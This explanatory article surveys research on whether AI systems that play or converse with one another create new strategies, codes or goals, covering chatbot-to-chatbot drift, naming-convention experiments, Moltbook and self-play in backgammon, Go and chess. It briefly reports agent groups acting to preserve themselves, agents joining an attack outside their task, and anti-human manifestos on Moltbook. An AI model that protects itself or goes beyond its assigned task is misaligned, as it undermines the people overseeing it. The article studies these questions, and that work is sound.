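# Whether AI systems that play or talk with one another produce new goals, strategies or languages

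## What it means for AI systems to play or talk with one another

AI systems increasingly interact with other AI systems. Game-playing programs practise against copies of themselves, one shop's pricing software reacts to another's, and chatbots exchange messages with no person in the conversation. Researchers disagree about whether this contact produces strategies, forms of communication or goals that nobody put into the systems, or only amplifies what each system had already learned in training.

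In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude chatbots, connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom." Each copy's reply became the other's next message. The conversations kept drifting towards consciousness and spiritual language, a pattern that Anthropic said emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors". Whether the two copies made something new together depends on what one copy would have written without the other, and on what counts as new.

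### Agents, rewards and language models

In the broad sense, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program that observes the board and moves a piece. Technology companies usually use the term more narrowly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and carries out complex tasks in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. A program that writes and tests software for hours meets both definitions, but a chess program meets only the broad one, which is more useful for studying interaction.

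An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, written π(a | o) for the probability that it takes action *a* when it observes *o*. A programmer can write a policy by hand ("if the rival's price falls, match it"), but most modern agents learn theirs. In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward, a number that the agent receives after acting, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. The agent starts with more or less random actions, and the learning algorithm makes those that tend to bring a higher total reward more probable, so nobody has to show the agent good moves. If the agent is a neural network, its weights determine its policy. These are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next, and learning changes them.

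A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns patterns from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, by predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue many kinds of text, such as a recipe, a sermon or an argument on a web forum. In post-training, developers turn this model into a product by training it further on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human judgements or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. A chatbot's polite manner comes mostly from post-training, but much of what it can write about comes from pretraining. Even a behaviour that was never rewarded may appear thousands of times in the pretraining text.

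A language model fits the broad definition of an agent because it takes the text so far as its observation and produces the next stretch of text as its action. When two models talk, each one's action becomes part of the other's observation.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that copying software costs very little, so a developer can spread the vast expense of a single training run over millions of instances. These instances all have the same weights, but they can have different conversations. A user can instruct one instance to argue for a motion and another to argue against it. Even two instances with identical instructions will soon write different things, because models usually pick their words partly by chance. Two instances can therefore look like different characters while running on the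 same policy.

### Four arrangements

Two features of an encounter between AI systems matter most when weighing evidence about novelty: whether the agents' weights change while they interact, and whether the partners are copies of one system or come from separate training runs.

| | The partners are copies | The partners have separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change | Self-play in training: a backgammon program plays itself and learns from each game | Separate learners: the pricing programs of two rival shops each learn from their own sales |
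| Weights stay fixed | Self-play without learning: two instances of one chatbot hold a conversation | Cross-play: one company's chatbot debates another's |

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Developers often keep old versions as opponents because a program that practises only against its current self can lose the ability to beat a style it has stopped using. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for any group of agents that run the same learning algorithm, even if each has its own weights. Two shops that bought the same pricing software would be engaged in self-play in this looser sense, but not under the survey's definition once their programs' weights had diverged.

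When both systems learn, each has to adapt to changes in the other. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors and one favours rock. The other learns to play paper, which makes scissors the better choice for the first, and then rock the better choice for the second. They can repeat this cycle for a long time, though neither would do so against an opponent that never changed. What they learn also lasts beyond the match, because it is stored in their weights.

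Two chatbots with fixed weights can influence each other only through the text of their conversation. A nickname they settle on disappears when someone starts a new conversation, unless the system saves notes or a developer later trains a model on the exchange. Such conversations are therefore poor evidence of lasting change in a model, but somewhat better evidence of how it already tended to behave in situations that training seldom covered.

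Copies of a model share all its quirks, which can reinforce one another in conversation. If a model tends slightly towards thanking whoever it talks to, so does its copy, and each round of thanks can prompt more. A partner from another training run might not return the thanks. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, point out that nearly all earlier studies of groups of language models used identical copies. They run twenty-turn debates on controversial topics, some between instances of one model and some between different models ("mixed-play"), with the debates between copies as a baseline. Without such a comparison, a finding about copies can't be assumed to hold for different models. Results from agents that learn as they interact can't safely be applied to fixed ones either. For example, a habit that two pricing programs acquire over a million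 rounds is weak evidence of what two finished chatbots will do in thirty messages.

Separate training is also a matter of degree. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet text. A developer may even train one model to imitate another's outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model then picks up habits from the one it imitates, even though it has its own weights. Two models from the same company may differ in size and share nearly everything else. So when two separately trained models behave alike, interaction is only one possible explanation, and it matters whether their data, architecture or developer differed.

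### Three yardsticks for "new"

Researchers call many things "emergent", and not all of them involve interaction. Bengio and colleagues call a capability emergent if it appears unexpectedly during training and would have been hard to predict even with full knowledge of the set-up. This definition concerns the limits of prediction, so a single model with no partner can have emergent capabilities in this sense. Three other criteria are more relevant to claims about what interaction adds.

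The data yardstick counts a behaviour as new if it was absent from the training data. This is easy to check for a backgammon program that began with random moves and never saw a human game, but harder for a language model, whose training data are vast and mostly unpublished. The result also depends on how finely one describes the behaviour, since almost any long paragraph that a model writes has a theme found in its training data, even if the exact wording is almost never there.

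Under the reward yardstick, a behaviour is new if the reward did not specify it. A reward for winning at chess does not specify sacrificing a knight, but it reinforces the sacrifice whenever it leads to a win. A behaviour can therefore count as new and still follow quite directly from the reward. Under a stricter version, a behaviour is new only if the reward did not favour it at all. Anthropic's remark about its conversations instead concerns what the developer intended. Human ratings that favour warm answers could push a model towards effusive gratitude even if nobody at the company intended it.

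The solo yardstick counts a behaviour as new if no agent shows it when tested alone. Hammond and colleagues similarly define emergent behaviour as behaviour that a whole made of interacting parts shows but none of the parts shows when viewed individually. They exclude mere accumulation, so a hundred advertisements posted by a hundred bots, one each, would not count as emergent.

Whether an agent shows a behaviour alone can depend on when it is tested. A program that learns an opening through self-play will afterwards use it against any opponent, so the opening is absent before training and present after it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish such cases, in which pressure from other agents teaches an individual a new skill, from cases where something exists only at the level of the group. It is also not obvious what "alone" means for a chatbot. Its next message depends on its weights, the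 text so far and chance, so if a person typed out the partner's half of the conversation word for word, the chatbot would be just as likely to give any particular reply. A fair solo test probably has to give the model a bland or scripted partner for the same number of turns, and the result may well depend on the script.

A behaviour can pass one yardstick and fail another. For example, two delivery robots might meet every day in a narrow corridor and receive a reward for getting past each other without a collision. After some weeks, both keep to the left. The reward didn't specify the left, since they would have earned the same by keeping to the right. When alone in the corridor, each robot drives down the middle. If the robots learned only from random movements, the habit is also absent from their training data, and it passes all three yardsticks. If they were instead steered by language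 models trained on many pages about driving on the left in Britain, the same habit would fail the data yardstick but might still pass the other two.

### Strategies, communication and goals

A strategy is a pattern in an agent's policy that improves its results when it deals with other agents. Forbidding the pattern and checking whether the results get worse tests whether it is a strategy. If a chess program always opens with the same pawn move but does just as well when that move is banned, the move is a habit, not a strategy.

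*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out two conditions for communication. Positive signalling holds when an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening holds when at least one message changes what the receiver does. Formally, the distance between π(o, m) and π(o, 0) is greater than zero for some message *m*, where π is the receiver's policy, o is its observation, 0 is an empty message, and the distance compares the courses of action that follow. Positive signalling alone does not establish communication, because the receiver may ignore even informative messages, a point that *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats. The test for communication is therefore to change only the message and see whether the receiver acts differently.

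Leaving everything else unchanged is important. Lowe and colleagues describe a game in which one agent always truthfully announces its move and the other picks the best reply. The payoffs change at random from round to round, so the best reply to the same announcement can change too. Averaged over many rounds, the messages and replies look unrelated, even though the second agent relies on the message in every round. Only a comparison within a single situation shows this.

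Goals are harder to define than strategies or languages. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict what the system does. In their example, it may be unreasonable to treat a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but treating the whole colony as having that goal can predict a great deal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops Dennett's idea into a formal measure. It uses models of cause and effect, on the ground that pursuing a goal means having a particular effect on one's surroundings. A rougher, non-mathematical test is to block an agent's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another.

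An agent that gives up at an obstacle may not have the goal in question, or it may be unable to get past the obstacle. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by measuring how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. Success is also hard to interpret, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), as systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that they have the intended objectives, because behaving well may also serve other objectives.

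One cannot infer an agent's goal from its reward either. The learning algorithm uses the reward as a signal during training, but the trained agent may pursue something that merely coincided with it. Suppose a program earns its reward by reaching an exit that is always on the right. The program may learn to head right, and it will keep doing so after someone moves the exit. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent has learned a goal that fits its training data but is wrong in new cases. This can happen to a single agent, so a surprising goal in a group of agents may have been present in each of them before they interacted.

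A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. A chess program protects its queen to win, and gives the queen up when that wins faster. This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of goal apart by providing the further end another way and seeing whether the agent drops the supposed means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and that capable agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same instrumental ones. If he is right, AI systems that begin to hoard resources or protect one another need not have acquired a new final goal.

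The same can happen to a group. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents working on a task might come to rely on one another until the group acts to preserve itself in order to finish the task, even though no single agent would show that aim. New instrumental goals like this arise easily, since any change of circumstances can produce one. A new final goal would be a much bigger discovery, and it would take longer observation to establish, because the two kinds of goal look the same over a short run of behaviour.

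## Three views of what interaction adds, and where they part

Researchers explain surprising behaviour between AI systems in three main ways. On the creation view, interaction produces things that were in neither the agents nor their training. On the amplification view, it strengthens and recombines tendencies that each agent already had. On the artefact view, most reported novelty comes from the set-up, human prompting or the observer's reading of the results. Someone might hold different views for different cases, such as creation for chess programs and amplification for chatbots.

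### The creation view

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitaire version of the board game Go. One player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia, and nearly all of the added difficulty comes from the opponent.

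Their general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner in surroundings that never change stops improving once it has found the best policy it can reach there.
2. If the surroundings include other learners, each improvement by one of them changes which policy works best for the rest.
3. A learner that merely pursues its own reward therefore keeps meeting new problems and has to find new behaviour to solve them.
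4. That new behaviour changes the problem for the others again.

Conclusion: learners that interact can supply one another with a long series of new problems, and so arrive at solutions that nobody designed.

Leibo and colleagues call such a series an autocurriculum. In an ordinary machine learning curriculum, a researcher picks a sequence of tasks to make learning easier. Building enough tasks by hand is slow, which Leibo and colleagues call "the problem problem". In an autocurriculum, the learners produce the tasks. They also avoid a familiar dilemma in reinforcement learning, whether to use the best action known so far or try something else. An agent can stick to what seems best and still encounter new situations, because the other agents have changed their behavior.

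Cooperation, like competition, can create new problems as it solves old ones. When herders share a pasture, each gains by adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The group can respond by punishing those who overuse it, but this creates a new problem, because punishing takes effort and each member would rather leave it to someone else.

Leibo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what "sometimes" happens, and they acknowledge its limits. The rock-paper-scissors cycle can go on forever without producing anything new. In games with few strategies, they expect learners to approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, at which point the pressure to change stops. Lasting progress also seems to need memory. They suggest that humans escaped the cycles through an unusually long cultural memory, and game-playing programs get a modest substitute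 by practising against older versions of themselves. The argument is about agents that learn, so it does not cover two chatbots with fixed weights.

A separate argument for creation does apply to fixed models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models meet in random pairs and earn points for choosing the same name. The instructions never mentioned a wider group, and no reward depended on what the group did. Each agent's choice depends on its record of past encounters, which depends on what the others chose. "Bias doesn't always come from within," Baronchelli said in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (City St George's). Through these encounters, the group can settle on a name that its members did not favour when tested alone.

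If the creation view is right, freezing or removing the other agents should stop novelty from appearing, and tests of single agents should be a poor guide to what a group will do. Agents that learn and remember should also keep inventing.

### A definition of endless novelty

"Keep coming" needs a stricter meaning, since a random number generator never stops producing new sequences. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer watches the system's outputs one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*, and E for an average over chance. The two conditions are:

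- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose someone studies a chess program's games for two weeks and then stops. Novelty means there are always later games that this person would predict even less well. Learnability means someone who watched for nine weeks would predict the tenth week's games better than the person who stopped after two.

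A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, because once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, there is nothing more to learn. If a remote control keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer may be surprised each time, but earlier channels don't help predict the next, so it fails the learnability condition. The rock-paper-scissors cycle also fails, because its surprises never get bigger.

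Whether a system's output counts as new and learnable depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system designs one aircraft after another. A mouse can't learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering can, and an alien who knows vastly more about aircraft may find nothing new in them. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of AdA, an agent trained on automatically selected tasks in a simulated 3D world, began to level off after about a month.

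Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a Go program that improved through self-play, as open-ended for human observers, though only within Go. Language models trained on a fixed body of text are not open-ended for any observer who can model that text, because such an observer eventually stops being surprised by their output. This reasoning fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. They also allow that a model could recombine ideas without end if something outside it checked which combinations were valid. A compiler or proof checker could do this, but a second chatbot that tends to agree with the first probably couldn't.

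The definition sets a standard for the creation view but is not an argument for it. It does not require more than one agent, though Hughes and colleagues say that having several learning agents is one possible source of continual change.

### The amplification view

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain why two copies of Claude drift into talk of consciousness and bliss. His explanation can be set out like this:

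1. Training leaves a model with slight tendencies, some too faint to notice in a single answer.
2. When two models talk, each reply becomes input for the next.
3. A model that reads text with a certain slant tends to answer with slightly more of it.
4. With no task and no person in the conversation, nothing pulls the text back.

Conclusion: after enough turns a faint tendency can dominate the conversation, even though neither model has contributed anything it did not already have.

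Alexander draws a comparison with image generation. When users asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times, the people in it turned into grotesque caricatures of black people. He suggests that the model had a very slight bias towards adding diversity, whose effect grew a little with each copy. No second agent was involved, which helps his case. If one model fed on its own output drifts in this way, a partner may add little beyond more text of a similar kind.

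Whether a slanted message draws a more slanted reply makes a large difference over a long conversation. If each reply expresses a theme 2% more strongly than the message before it, the theme is about seven times as strong after a hundred replies (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2), whereas if each reply expresses it 2% less strongly, about an eighth of its strength is left (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A tendency that looks the same in a single answer can therefore come to dominate a conversation or die out, depending on how the model responds to seeing it in the previous message.

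Alexander thinks Claude's tendency arose because models play characters more than they have traits, though he calls this "just a theory". A model trained to be friendly, compassionate and curious may settle on a character with those traits, "kind of a hippie", and take on that character's other interests too. Those interests don't show when someone asks about flatworm genetics, but they can emerge in a conversation with no set topic.

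The amplification theory is also easy to apply after the fact, because wherever a conversation ends up, one can suppose that the model had a faint bias in that direction. A fair test has to measure that bias first. Ko and Geiping come close to this when they use debates between copies of each model to predict where two different models will end up together. They find that most models move part of the way towards their partner's usual endpoint. But they also find a good deal of movement in other directions, and opinions did not steadily become more extreme. One would not expect either result from simple amplification.

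The amplification view predicts that one model's conversations will end in similar places from many different starts, and that the model will often reach the same places when talking to itself or to a bland script. Pairs of different models should end up somewhere between their separate habits, closer to those of the model whose habits are harder to shift. A group left alone for a long time should become more repetitive.

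### The artefact view

Several groups of sceptics have reached this view from different directions, and together their case is:

1. The designers of an experiment choose the agents' vocabulary, memory, rewards and instructions.
2. The structure that impresses observers often appears only when those choices leave the agents little alternative.
3. Common measures can register communication where none takes place.
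4. Language models have read about games, groups and invented languages, and their owners can tell them what to write.

Conclusion: a striking result is weak evidence of creation until someone has ruled out the design, the measure, the training text and the owner.

The point about design comes from Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, whose agents developed a code with reusable parts, like words, only after the researchers had cut the agents' vocabulary and memory. The point about measures comes from Lowe and colleagues, who found that agents' messages could match their actions even when no other agent received those messages. Both results still leave some support for the creation view. Kottur and colleagues' agents always found a working code that nobody had supplied, though without help they did not find one that resembled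 human language.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, apply the objection about training text to the naming experiment. They showed the game's rules to a range of language models and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents in the experiment might therefore have been reproducing research from their training text. Barrie and Törnberg would find the evidence more persuasive if no model could have seen the game before, or if the experimenters controlled the models' training data.

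In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models assumed the game had only two players. If agents in a large group rigidly followed the models' advice, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. An agent also can't predict which name will win just from knowing that such games converge. This seems a good answer to the claim that the models recited the outcome. It is a weaker answer to the milder claim that they recited a sensible rule for each round, which the researchers more or less concede is possible.

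Human prompting became a serious issue with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion and issue manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence. The agents' software wakes them on a regular cycle, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A low ratio suggests the software was running on schedule, and a high one suggests a person intervened. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts to classify looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Li traced none of six viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent.

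Timing is indirect evidence, however, because an owner who wakes an agent at odd hours has not necessarily told it what to write. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular posters came back first. But owners had to log their agents in again, so the check may show only which owners were paying attention. Regular timing doesn't establish independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

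Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 Moltbook agents over a longer period. The agents' output became less varied and slightly more similar across agents, as the amplification view predicts. A minority stayed inventive, and their owners tended to give them unusual material and step in when they grew repetitive. This is a correlation based on interviews with only eleven owners, but it suggests that much of the lasting novelty came from people.

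If the artefact view is right, reported inventions should become less common as controls improve. They should disappear when experimenters scramble the messages, loosen the constraints or keep owners from intervening, and they should be rarest in tasks that have no counterpart in the training text.

### Where the disagreement is real

The disagreement is partly about words. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so in one sense no chess strategy goes beyond what the payoffs imply. This argument is strong for small games, because a mathematician can work out the equilibrium without running any agents. Nobody can do that for chess or Go, and calling a strategy "implied" does not explain how a program found it. The useful question is whether a learner would have found the same strategy with equal practice against opponents that never adapted. Leibo and colleagues expect that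 it often would not, because changing opponents push a learner out of mediocre solutions where it would otherwise stay stuck.

A harder test for the creation view is whether separately trained partners can build on one another's inventions. Copies trained together share a history, so a trick that works between them may be useless to other agents. For inventions to accumulate, a newcomer has to take up another agent's idea, improve it and pass it on. Under the amplification view, the partners should instead blend, with one drifting towards the other's habits. Moltbook offers little support for accumulation. Li found that 93.8% of comments there answered a post directly, so few exchanges lasted long enough for agents to build on one another's ideas. A better test would compare what a chain of different models achieves with what each achieves alone in the same number of steps.

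The views also conflict over codes. Kottur and colleagues rewarded their agents for a task that required signals, and the naming experiment gave points for a match, so a sceptic can fairly say that these agents did what they were rewarded for doing. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points to simulated worlds in which agents started calling independent reviewers "cold hands", though nobody had requested or rewarded new expressions. He adds that the agents have not been shown to invent a whole language, and that the experimenters ran each world only once. Defenders of the artefact view can still reply that the agents may have been recalling a pattern, since the training text is full of groups that coin slang. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats separating such recall from the effects of interaction as an open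 problem.

The dispute over groups and their members is largely about what counts as testing an agent alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a single model was to pick each of two names for every possible memory of past rounds, then used those probabilities to simulate whole populations. A model can be neutral when its memory is empty, which is what the usual solo test measures, and favor one name after certain histories. In that sense, the individual policy already contained the group's bias. But which histories come up, and how often, depends on the group, including its size, so nobody could predict the outcome from a few solo trials. Both sides can accept all of this. How much solo testing it takes to predict a group is still an open question.

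Conformity can widen the gap. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) applies the Curie–Weiss model, from the physics of magnets, to groups of language models. In a textbook form of the model, an agent adopts an opinion with probability ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)], where *m* is the opinion's lead in the group (from −1 to 1), β is the strength of the majority's influence and *h* is the agent's own bias. If β = 1.5 and *h* = −0.05, an agent leans slightly against the opinion, adopting it 47.5% of the time when neither side has a majority. Yet a large group that starts with a strong majority in favour will settle at about 92% support. The model uses only built-in tendencies, as the amplification view requires, but the group still settles on an opinion that its members would lean against on their own.

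The arguments that interaction creates something new are weakest for goals, where the stakes are highest. In the autocurriculum argument, each learner's reward stays the same and the best way to earn it changes, so the argument supports new strategies and new instrumental goals. A new final goal could arise only indirectly, because other agents change the situations in which a learner trains, and training in different situations may lead it to value something else. The group argument doesn't establish new final goals either, because a group can share a habit that none of its members has as an aim. Baronchelli recounts a case in which agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task because helping the wider group seemed useful, which sounds like an instrumental goal rather than a final one.

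## New strategies from self-play in games

Board games provide the strongest evidence for the creation view because a program can learn them starting from random moves, without seeing a human game. Its strategies must then come from the rules, the reward, the learning algorithm and its own practice. People have recorded and analysed some of these games for centuries, so researchers can fairly easily check whether a strategy is new to human players. The program's goal is even easier to check because a programmer wrote it down before training.

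### The training loop

In the simplest form of self-play training, one network plays both sides:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its moves are more or less random.
2. It chooses moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the winner's moves become more probable in similar positions and the loser's less probable.
4. The adjusted network takes over both sides, and the loop returns to step 2.

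The network learns very little from one game, because winners make bad moves too. But over thousands of games, good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The two sides are also always equally strong, so the network has both wins and losses to compare at every stage. A beginner who only plays a champion, by contrast, loses whatever he tries, so he can't tell his better moves from his worse ones.

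### Why the latest opponent is not enough

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version of a program learns only the best reply to the version before it, every version beats its predecessor, but the fourth plays the same move as the first.

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a method, now known as fictitious play, that avoids this. Each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. If *r* earlier versions play rock, *p* play paper and *s* play scissors, and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the total scores against them are:

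- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

Suppose the first version plays rock, and a new version keeps its predecessor's move when two moves tie for best against all earlier versions. The next three versions play paper, the six after that play scissors, and then the versions return to rock. The runs keep getting longer, but more slowly than the group grows, so the shares of the three moves even out. After 136 versions, 40.4% have played rock, 26.5% paper and 33.1% scissors. After 14,851 versions, the shares are 34.0%, 32.7% and 33.3%.

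In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can gain an edge over a player who picks each move with probability one third, which makes this strategy the game's Nash equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. But when each version of a player always makes the same move, only the average across versions converges, and anyone who knows a version's move can beat it. A developer who keeps only the newest version therefore loses the mixture that made the group hard to beat.

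Later systems therefore trained against pools of opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, practised in a league of past versions and rivals, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. Some researchers expected games such as Go to need this less, which later proved wrong in an important way. They had argued that cycles should be rare among strong Go players, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C.

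### Backgammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the first famous success of self-play with a neural network. TD-Gammon's network estimates how a backgammon game will end from a given position. To choose a move, the program rates the position that each legal move would produce and plays the move with the best rating. It does this for both sides, even at the start of training, when its estimates are random and a game can last thousands of moves.

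TD-Gammon does not wait for the final result before it learns. After each move, it compares its new estimate with its previous one and changes its weights *w* by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Here Y(t) is the estimate at move *t*, α is a small number that sets the learning speed, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% in one move, the network learns to rate the positions that led there a little higher. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the estimates gradually come to reflect real wins and losses.

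In one experiment the network received only the number of checkers at each location on the board. It learned simple tactics, such as hitting exposed checkers, within a few thousand games, and subtler ones after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, a program Tesauro had trained on human experts' games.

For the version of TD-Gammon that influenced human players, Tesauro added hand-made measurements that experts consider important, which made the program much stronger. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope that the opponent misses it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers as the better move. After the former world champion Bill Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split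 and won tournaments with it. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

The strategy was new, at least to the experts of the time, and it worked for people who had never trained with the program. The published analysis came from TD-Gammon itself, which played out each option thousands of times, so it could have repeated any mistake the program made in judging such positions. The tournaments provided a separate check. TD-Gammon's goal was the ordinary one of winning as many points as possible.

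It is less clear how much credit belongs to Tesauro's learning rule. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, replaced it with a much cruder method. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly altered copies, and moved its weights towards those of copies that won. This too produced a competitive player. Repeated contests between versions, together with some feature of backgammon, apparently explain much of the success.

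Tesauro thought the dice were part of the reason. They push players into positions neither would have chosen, so the program has to learn about a wide range of positions. He warned that a program learning a game without dice might explore only a narrow part of it and settle on a "horrible strategy" that looks fine as long as it plays only itself.

### Go and chess

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, first learned from human expert games and then improved through self-play. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started self-play with only the rules. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, using its network to decide which ones to examine. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked without it, so the network was trained to pick the search's move and to predict the winner. The improved network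 then guided later searches. Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and it later won a match against that version by 100 games to 0.

The clearest evidence of new strategy is in *joseki*, the standard exchanges that Go players have worked out for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero found several that professionals use, and later favored variations that people did not know. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* quotes DeepMind's description of "non-standard strategies beyond the scope of traditional Go knowledge". Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) note that the program learned ladders, long zigzag captures that human beginners learn early, only much later in training.

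AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, so both the familiar and the unfamiliar sequences count as new if the test is whether they came from human data. The familiar ones also support critics who say that the rules already contain the strategies. Human players and a program that never saw their games arrived at the same corner moves, so the game itself probably leads there, and the unfamiliar variations may also follow from the rules. But human players had not found those variations in centuries of play. A version trained on human games learned faster at first but ended up weaker, which suggests that human habits can hold a program back as well as help it.

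DeepMind then applied almost the same method to other games with a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts this approach with earlier chess programs, which engineers had tuned heavily to a single game. AlphaZero won its chess matches against the leading program, Stockfish, and won 91.2% of its games against a champion program for shogi, or Japanese chess. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* reports that AlphaZero discovered familiar human ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure, along with ideas of its own. Again only the strategies were new, since AlphaZero's goal was always to win, even when it began by playing random moves.

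### What people learned from the programs

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived, which suggests that these moves are useful beyond games between copies of a program. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how good each decision was, comparing it with alternatives across 58 billion game patterns that could have arisen but didn't. After the programs arrived, moves that nobody had played before became more common and were more strongly associated with good decisions than they had been earlier.

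This study used a Go program as the judge, so part of the improvement may just be people playing more like that program. Since such programs beat every human player, playing more like one is still a reasonable sign of progress.

The timing also suggests that AlphaGo does not explain all of the change in professional play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as a network and calculated how strongly a change in one part would affect the rest. Tension was fairly steady until it began to rise in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before the rise. The early rise coincided with weaker programs that already used tree search, but it could have had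 other causes.

Cerioli and colleagues also found that in tournaments between different Go programs, moves landed further from the previous move and closer to the edge than human moves did, while human play had shifted slightly the other way since 2016. Modern professionals, they found, hadn't simply copied where the programs put their stones. If professionals learned from the programs, they probably learned to cope with several unsettled fights at once.

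Schut and colleagues (2025) tested such learning more directly in chess. They searched AlphaZero's network for concepts missing from human games, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four afterwards did better on positions of the same kind. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that observers only imagine the novelty in AlphaZero's play.

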